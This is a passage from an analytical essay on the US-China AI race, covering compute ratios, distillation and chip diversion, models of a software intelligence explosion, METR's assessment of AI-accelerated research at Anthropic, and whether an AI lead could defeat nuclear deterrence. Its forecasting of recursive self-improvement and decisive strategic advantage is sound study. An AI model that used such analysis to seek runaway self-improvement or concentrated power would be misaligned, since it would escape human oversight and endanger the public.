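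The last row of the table measures the lead differently. Most published estimates give the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, while T in the formula is the time until the follower reaches the leader's current level. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate. If the leader has recently sped up, the backward-looking estimate is shorter than T, because the leader closed that gap faster than the follower will. T is more useful for planning, but it has to be forecast, and scaling01's forecast ranges from 6.6 to 12.5 months.

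All of these estimates also depend on when companies release their models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before its limited release in April, and scaling01 suspects that American labs were holding back stronger systems when Kimi K3 appeared. By December, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though it had matched an American closed model on another index within 93 days.

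Two widely repeated figures are harder to use. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the performance gap between US and Chinese models shrank from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). A percentage of a test score can't be turned into months without knowing how quickly scores are rising. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, were four months behind closed ones on its general index in early 2026. In October, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put their lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the US.

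*On Kimi K3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. For general ability, the best range for 2026 is probably four to eight months, which at tenfold annual growth means an effective ratio of about 2 to 5. Mowshowitz added that "the months are denser now", because progress had sped up. A lead can therefore shrink in months while the capability gap stays the same.

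### Where the missing months go

If the United States has 6 to 10 times as much compute but only about a fourfold effective advantage, followers must be making up part of the difference.

CSIS argues that China needs only one lab with enough chips to compete, so national totals are the wrong measure. In 2025 the largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips, a small fraction of China's stock, and CSIS thought China could also match clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. Matching American clusters this way gets harder as training runs grow. If current trends continue, a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030.

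Concentrating its chips could help Beijing in the future, but it explains less of China's progress so far. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) combined. Yet Z.AI and Moonshot, neither of them a giant, were producing some of China's best models by mid-2026, so they must have been getting more out of each chip.

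Epoch considers three ways they could do so, and whether each helps the lab with fewer chips more than the lab with more chips.

Epoch expects the richer labs to find new methods at least as fast as Chinese labs, which counts against the explanation that scarcity makes Chinese labs more inventive. Testing ideas takes chips, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. DeepSeek has found several clever ways to save computation, but Google and OpenAI developed most of the big advances, including reasoning models, so I think Epoch is right.

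Leading AI developers still waste a lot of compute. In Epoch's data, xAI's Grok 3 scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month earlier, but used nearly 90 times as much training compute.

Followers can also copy the leader. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. American labs now publish much less, but Heim said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that anyone who went to the right parties in San Francisco could learn how to make huge efficiency gains.

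The formula already assumes that both sides have the same algorithms, so copying explains less of the shortfall than it might seem to. Copying does prevent a longer lead. If the leader's algorithms stayed a year ahead, and a year of progress made them three times as efficient, a 10-to-1 advantage in chips would become 30 to 1 in effective compute, and the lead would grow from twelve months to almost eighteen. Copying also takes time, since a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it.

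Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps whoever is behind. Epoch's patchy evidence suggests that it can reduce the computation needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) kept most of R1's ability, scoring 62% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34%.

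Distilling R1 in this way takes about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. If distillation cut the compute a follower needs by only 2.6 times, a 10-to-1 advantage would shrink to 3.8 to 1, and a one-year lead to seven months. Distillation could therefore explain the whole discrepancy, although nobody has measured how much it contributed. Followers may also be further behind than benchmarks suggest, since distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

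The remaining route is to get more chips than the official count includes. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The biggest single leak was probably Huawei's use of a Chinese proxy company to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon from which its processors are built. Heim estimates that the dies provided as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s, far more than the tens of thousands of chips in typical smuggling estimates.

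Today's gap between models partly reflects earlier chip purchases. The first export controls, in 2022, let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips to China for another year, and DeepSeek reportedly had 20,000 A100s from before the rules. A 25-to-1 ratio in new chip production would therefore take some time to show up in benchmarks.

The US government and American labs are trying to close two of these routes. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reports that Z.AI has missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. The new rule on overseas data centres could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

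If each release still brought the same improvement, doubling the interval would cut Moonshot's annual growth from tenfold to about 3.2-fold. The same ratio would then amount to a lead of fourteen months instead of seven. This is a worst case, because Moonshot may keep some of its access and could find better algorithms or more Chinese chips. But it shows why the November rule might matter more than you would expect from the number of chips involved.

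Epoch concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference, and that the gap between the countries is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It is much less sure about the longer run, when China may produce far more of its own chips. Tang Jie, Z.AI's chief executive, has said that the gap may be widening.

### What a lead in months leaves out

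Heim thinks people focus too much on matching models and so miss most of what export controls do. He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent flagship product, but a competitor with ten can make more of it, try more designs and spread its costs over more sales. Likewise, a Chinese lab can gather enough chips for one strong model while China as a whole lacks the chips to run it widely or support many competing labs.

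The shortage can also reinforce itself. A lab that can serve a million users instead of ten million collects less data and earns less money, so it can buy fewer chips for its next model. Heim also argues that a country with a tenth of its rival's compute could match the rival on every benchmark and still have an AI workforce only about a tenth as large.

Heim expected China to match American models during 2025, and on Epoch's index it didn't. That mistake doesn't weaken his argument that parity between models would matter less than people feared. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, raised a stronger objection in the same ChinaTalk discussion. He pointed out that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States at the time, whereas a shortage would normally push prices up. Chinese companies may therefore have had little use for more chips. By 2026, though,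 Anthropic could cite executives at top Chinese labs who named compute as a main constraint.

Months of lead and numbers of AI workers therefore have to be counted separately. Distillation can shorten the lead in months, but it doesn't give the follower more chips to run the resulting model. Some of the leader's extra AI workers can also do AI research. Epoch describes the gains from this in April 2026 as perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing", and expects them to become much larger within a few years. Larger gains could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of chips stays the same.

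## How AI that does AI research changes the gap

The formula that converts a compute ratio into months assumes steady growth. That was a fair approximation while people did nearly all AI research, because the number of good researchers rises slowly. If AI takes over the research, the workforce can grow as fast as the technology it improves, and a lag of a few months can mean a much bigger difference in ability than before.

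### The feedback loop

A lab first trains a model that can do research, which means writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It then runs many copies of the model to look for better algorithms. A better algorithm lets the lab run more copies on the chips it already has, or train a smarter model. The additional or smarter copies then look for even better algorithms, and the cycle repeats. The explosion is called "software-only" because it doesn't require new chips.

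Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI can do all AI research without people. They estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect this to reach many millions within a few years. The world has perhaps hundreds of thousands of human AI researchers, most of whom don't work on the most advanced systems.

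The first automated researchers might be very inefficient. If each needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But on the trends Forethought describes, AI research effort would then grow about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. It would grow tenfold because models get cheaper to run, and another 2.5-fold because labs buy more chips.

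A bigger workforce speeds up progress, but progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary lab that starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the lab's software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which take two researchers three months. The third needs 18, which take four researchers four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. The intervals shrink so fast that they add up to only eight months. The arithmetic gives infinite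 efficiency at that point, but a real lab would run into physical limits first.

Eth and Davidson summarise the balance between these two forces in a single number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency (or gains equally useful new abilities) each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort includes all the research ever done in the field.

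To double software once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, but the lab now has twice the workforce. The time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, this factor is 1 and software doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

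| r | Each doubling takes | Next three doublings, in days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 41, 55, 74 | Slows down, after gaining about 30-fold in just under a year |
| 1 | As long as the last | 30, 30, 30 | Grows about 4,000-fold a year |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | 25, 20, 17 | Reaches the mathematical limit in 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 19, 12, 8 | Reaches the mathematical limit in 2.7 months |

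Even the first row describes a remarkable year. Eth and Davidson think a 30-fold gain is roughly comparable to the current annual improvement in the best systems, which comes partly from buying many more chips. The gain in the first row would come when AI could already replace the people who build it.

### What r might be

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also make a crude estimate of around 4 for algorithms in general. They compare a median efficiency gain of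 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains that these figures leave out. Labs also improve models after training, for example by giving them tools or better prompts, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency could double it again. That gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers made these gains while their supply of chips was growing, so Eth and Davidson reduce the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the supply stops growing. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion in that case at 30% to 60%, if society doesn't intervene.

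The adjustments affect the answer more than the data do. Two upward corrections of up to a factor of two, followed by a downward one of about the same size, could move almost any of the original estimates across 1. Chess engines and logic solvers are also very different from language models. The model is still useful because it shows what a forecaster has to know to predict an explosion, but a confident forecast would need much better measurements of r than anyone has published.

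r must also fall eventually, since no amount of research can improve software beyond what the hardware physically allows. Eth and Davidson expect that limit to be far above the first automated researchers. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and age 30, while the largest training runs were already close to 10^26 when they wrote. If evolution could produce a researcher with a hundredth of the computation, engineers probably have a lot of room left.

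Training could also slow the loop, because each new generation of models takes months to train. Labs could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they will fit into eight months. Davidson estimates that training would multiply the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI by one to three, a range that matters a great deal to a leader who is eight months ahead.

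The need for human work may also slow the lab. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only humans can do. In this model, better technology lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that need a human. Making AI more efficient at the tasks it already does helps less and less while the remaining tasks still need a person. A lab that automates 95% of its research could therefore progress at a pace much closer to today's than to that of an intelligence explosion.

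The model deliberately leaves out the chips that experiments use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes them, along with possible shortages of human labour, training compute, inference compute and data. It separates two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find further improvements. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and that AI finds further improvements. A shortage of any of these inputs can weaken the second loop.

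### Whether experiments need more chips

Chips for experiments are the most disputed of these bottlenecks. A million AI researchers with only as many chips as a thousand human researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Economists describe this problem with a substitution model, in which the pace of research depends on two inputs, compute (K) and cognitive labour (L). A common version with equal weights is

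pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and adding labour while compute stays fixed raises the pace towards a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) × K. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

| ρ | σ | Fastest possible software progress with today's chips |
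|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7, and argued that a similar value would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes this argument and tries to answer it. Both sides used estimates from manufacturing because nobody had measured the elasticity for AI research.

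*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily compute can replace labour in AI research. It uses data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. If a lab can easily replace people with chips, it should switch heavily towards chips as they get cheaper relative to wages. The paper's first specification tests this and finds an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

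Their second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. It counts these experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. This gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

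The two specifications give opposite answers because they measure the price of research compute differently. Over the period, labs shifted their research budgets from wages to compute. The first specification uses the price of raw compute, which fell sharply, so the shift looks like labs choosing the cheaper input. The second uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so fast. By that measure, labs were spending more of their budgets on an input that was getting more expensive, as you would expect if they couldn't do without it.

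Whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements nearly decides whether an explosion is possible. If they are substitutes, the usual condition applies, that r exceeds 1. If they are complements, software progress can explode with fixed hardware only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

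Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. It put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". The first estimate is also doubtful, because if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the answer.

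Forethought's best reply to the second specification is that algorithmic progress didn't slow, even though the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed. Labs seem able to learn from small experiments instead. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

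This reply doesn't fully answer the sceptic. Labs also had far more chips for small and medium-sized experiments every year, so the same history doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Forethought answers that better algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs, so labs could run more experiments on the same chips. That works if experiments on models of a fixed size remain informative, but not if each new generation of AI behaves differently enough that researchers have to experiment on models nearly as large.

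Forethought also objects to using manufacturing data at all. Studies of manufacturing typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also count additional workers without accounting for smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the number of researchers is a poor measure of what smarter AI would add.

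Forethought favours a ρ between −0.2 and 0, where the ceiling is at least 32 times today's pace and would hardly matter early on. It gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very large software explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. That increase is near the low end of the range for the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Eth and Davidson gave a 30% to 60% chance to a less demanding event, so the two forecasts conflict less than they appear to.

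### Evidence from 2026

AI already does much of the work the loop requires. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks that estimate is also somewhat too high.

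METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, criticised this kind of evidence in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It said the company's staff survey showed little about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's test results are more useful. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. AI is already much better than people at well-defined experiments of this kind.

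Anthropic's evidence on judgement is weaker. The company deliberately chose 129 moments when researchers had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. But choosing those moments made the human easier to beat, and another copy of Claude did the judging. Anthropic says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose which goals to pursue. Such choices are the human-only tasks that could hold back the whole process.

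Output per engineer is also a poor measure of how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

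The estimate is quite uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

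Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The company also had some reason to prefer a lower speedup estimate, because in August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report in which the company was less sure, and from which METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

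METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds its own successors) less than a year away. A doubled pace isn't enough to support that extrapolation, because AI that adds a lot of research effort would speed up progress for a while even if r were 0.7. Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing throughout the period, so its results can't show whether a software-only explosion would stall.

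### What acceleration does to an eight-month lag

Suppose a follower reaches each level of effective compute eight months after the leader. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader always has 10^(8/12), or 4.6, times as much as the follower. If both sides doubled their pace, to a hundredfold a year, the same eight-month lag would give the leader 21.5 times as much. If only the leader doubled its pace, its advantage would grow tenfold every year, and after one year the follower would need 20 months at its old pace to reach the level the leader had by then. Copying the leader would probably keep the gap from growing that fast.

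These are still steady rates. In an explosion the rate itself keeps rising. A simple curve for this is

C(t) = 1 / (1 − t/24)

where C is effective compute relative to the start and t is time in months. It doubles after twelve months, then after six more, then after another three. The follower is on the same curve eight months later.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
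| 20 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 22 | 12 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 23 | 24 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 23½ | 48 | 2.8 | 17 |

The ratio stays below the steady-growth figure of 4.6 until almost month 22. An observer at month 20 might conclude that the lead was worth less than expected, but by month 23 the leader would be ahead by a factor of nine. The curve is only an illustration, and it assumes that research never gets harder. A curve with r = 2 that reached its limit in the same month would have to grow faster at the start, and its ratio would be 9 at month 20 and 81 at month 23.

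No real process follows such a curve all the way to month 24, where it becomes infinite. Suppose progress stops at the level the leader reaches in month 23, perhaps because the software is close to its physical limits. The follower keeps improving, so the leader's advantage falls from 9 to 5 by month 27 and to 3 by month 29, and the two are level in month 31. An explosion that stops therefore makes the gap much larger without making it last any longer. The leader has eight months to use its advantage, however steep the curve was.

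The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a takeoff on roughly this timescale. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the group estimates 18 months between an "Automated Coder", which fully automates software engineering, and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, assuming nobody slows development down. The group puts the leading country's current lead at four to eight months.

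In Gan's numerical model, which is based on these judgements, AI does research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning, given the same compute, and compute doubles every six months. In one of Gan's illustrations, quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, so the growth in compute multiplies research speed by another 2.8. The leading lab would then work about 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning.

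Most of the progress on this path comes late. When the leader finishes, a follower eight months behind has covered only about 21% of the distance on Gan's capability index, and a follower four months behind about 41%. Both followers have automated coders, but neither is close to having AI that outperforms every human expert. The AI Futures Project's judgements imply that a lead that already exists would produce a very large gap in capability. They also imply that the follower would close this gap within months if the leader stopped there and the follower could keep up the same pace.

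### Chips or a head start

Whether the follower can keep up depends on a disputed question: how far AI labour can replace the compute used for experiments. If compute and labour are complements, the maximum research speed is proportional to the number of chips. With the substitution parameter ρ at −0.4, unlimited AI researchers could make the leader's software progress about six times as fast as it is now. A follower with a tenth of the chips could reach only 0.6 times the leader's present pace, unless it copied the leader's discoveries. Takeoff would be slower, but the compute lead would be worth more, because the side with more chips would keep improving its algorithms faster. Export controls would then slow China's software progress as well as limit how much software it could run.

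If labour can replace experiments, takeoff is faster, but chips still matter because the AI systems doing the research run on them. If research speed is proportional to the number of copies a country can run, a country with ten times as many chips as its rival needs a tenth of the time to make the same progress from the same software. If it needs three months, its rival needs 30, so even a six-month head start in software would not let the rival finish first.

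If the explosion were six times faster for both countries, the one with more chips would need two weeks and the other would need five months. If the country with fewer chips started six months earlier, it would finish before its rival had begun. A faster explosion makes the first country to start more likely to win, whatever the chip counts. Assuming that research speed is proportional to chip count also exaggerates the value of chips, since researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If ten times as many copies made research only about three times as fast, the country with fewer chips could win with a much shorter head start.

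The United States currently leads in both chips and software, but it has to choose which lead to protect. A rival can't copy a hundred thousand chips, but it could quickly wipe out a software lead by stealing an algorithm or a finished model. Washington's policy of guarding chips more closely than model weights makes sense if experiments are the bottleneck. In a software-only explosion, it would leave the more valuable software lead exposed to theft.

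AI could also speed up progress by designing better chips or automating the factories that make them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. An explosion across the whole chip industry would start more gradually and involve many countries, so a leader would depend on foreign suppliers and its rivals would have more warning.

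## Whether a lead could overcome an armed rival

An explosion in AI research could turn an eight-month lag into a very large capability gap, at least for a while. The gap would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader could convert it into power no rival can resist. A rival with nuclear weapons is the hardest to overcome because it can destroy the leader's cities even after losing on the battlefield.

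Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In a chapter of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size and strength, and conflict with them to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can win the auction.

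In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (first published in Foreign Affairs as *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*), Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) make a similar point about Russia, whose economy is roughly a fifteenth the size of America's. They argue that an AI lead won't let one nuclear power fully impose its will on another while both can still retaliate.

### The Gulf War comparison

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks superintelligence would take away a rival's ability to retaliate. He draws on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's victory to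 a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions and better sensors. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

If a century of progress takes a decade, each year of lead is worth ten years of military technology. A lead of two to three years then matches the 20 to 30 year technology gap in the Gulf War, but a lead of eight months is worth only about seven years. For eight months to match that gap, military technology would have to advance by 30 to 45 years every year.

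The coalition had also already built its weapons and trained its troops to use them, whereas a lead in AI is at first only a lead in models. And Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it couldn't respond to the loss of its army by destroying American cities. Aschenbrenner addresses nuclear rivals separately. He expects mass-produced interceptors, better sensors that can find even the quietest submarines, and tiny drones that can sabotage missiles on the ground.

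### What a disarming attack would need

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways to defeat a second strike. The leader could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, disable the command systems that would order a launch, or intercept the missiles in flight. It could also combine partial successes from all three.

The leader would have to succeed almost completely. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden weapons and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. If missile defences then stop nine in ten of the surviving weapons, the chance that no weapon gets through rises to 90%. In practice the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because one mistake about how the rival hides its weapons could cause many of the attacks to fail at once.

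Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and navies make them so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and could operate fleets of underwater drones. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Winter-Levy pointed out that most such drones cannot operate for long, and that a rival could sabotage sensors in its own waters, jam signals or play recordings of submarines as decoys. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous. Winter-Levy cited an analysis in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

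The Cold War offers some evidence on the other side. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale writes that the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines, and that many Americans in the 1980s believed their country was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy thinks the advantage was never large enough for a fully disarming attack. The United States keeps a much higher share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, so it would have the most to lose if the technology for finding submarines spread.

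Mobile launchers are probably more exposed. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, which move between hiding places such as tunnels and bridges. AI is well suited to finding a known type of vehicle in a huge collection of images, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it could shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. But a rival can counter this cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving its trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

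AI could threaten some command systems more than others. Some Chinese, Russian and American bunkers are at least 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so better tracking wouldn't help an attacker destroy them. Cyber attacks are much harder to assess. They might delay a rival's response while the leader attacked its weapons, but the leader couldn't test them on the rival's networks without appearing to start a nuclear war. Retaliation may not require an order from the capital. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was gone.

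Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate that AGI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves an enemy unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. That would be a great advantage, but the enemy would still have its missiles.

Missile defence has to work in less than 30 minutes against warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55% chance of a hit, according to Pimpale. If it fired four at each warhead, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping each one, but it could engage only 11 warheads, and China has hundreds of missiles. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and make interceptors cheaper, but a rival could add more decoys or find another means of delivery. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles.

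Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. If the missiles had been nuclear, the 1% that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions.

A leader also couldn't rehearse a disarming attack. Fearon doesn't see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to work the first time and nobody can test them together. This argument seems stronger than claims about particular sensors, because it would still apply if the sensors became excellent. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data may be too hard for any possible computer, though Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours he wasn't sure he would go that far.

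Fearon concedes that AI able to brainwash a country's leaders would get around all these obstacles. He isn't sure nuclear weapons would then be among that country's top five problems.

Some strategists don't require an attack to destroy a rival's whole arsenal. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A country that could destroy 90% of its rival's arsenal might make more credible threats in a crisis. Most academics reply that the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. AI is much more likely to enable a country to destroy 90% of an arsenal than all of it, so a lead could provide some extra leverage even if it never allowed a safe first strike.

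### Whether AI could make disarmament affordable

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) supports Aschenbrenner's side without assuming superintelligence or new physics. He argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been prohibitively expensive, but that AI could change this by the mid-2030s.

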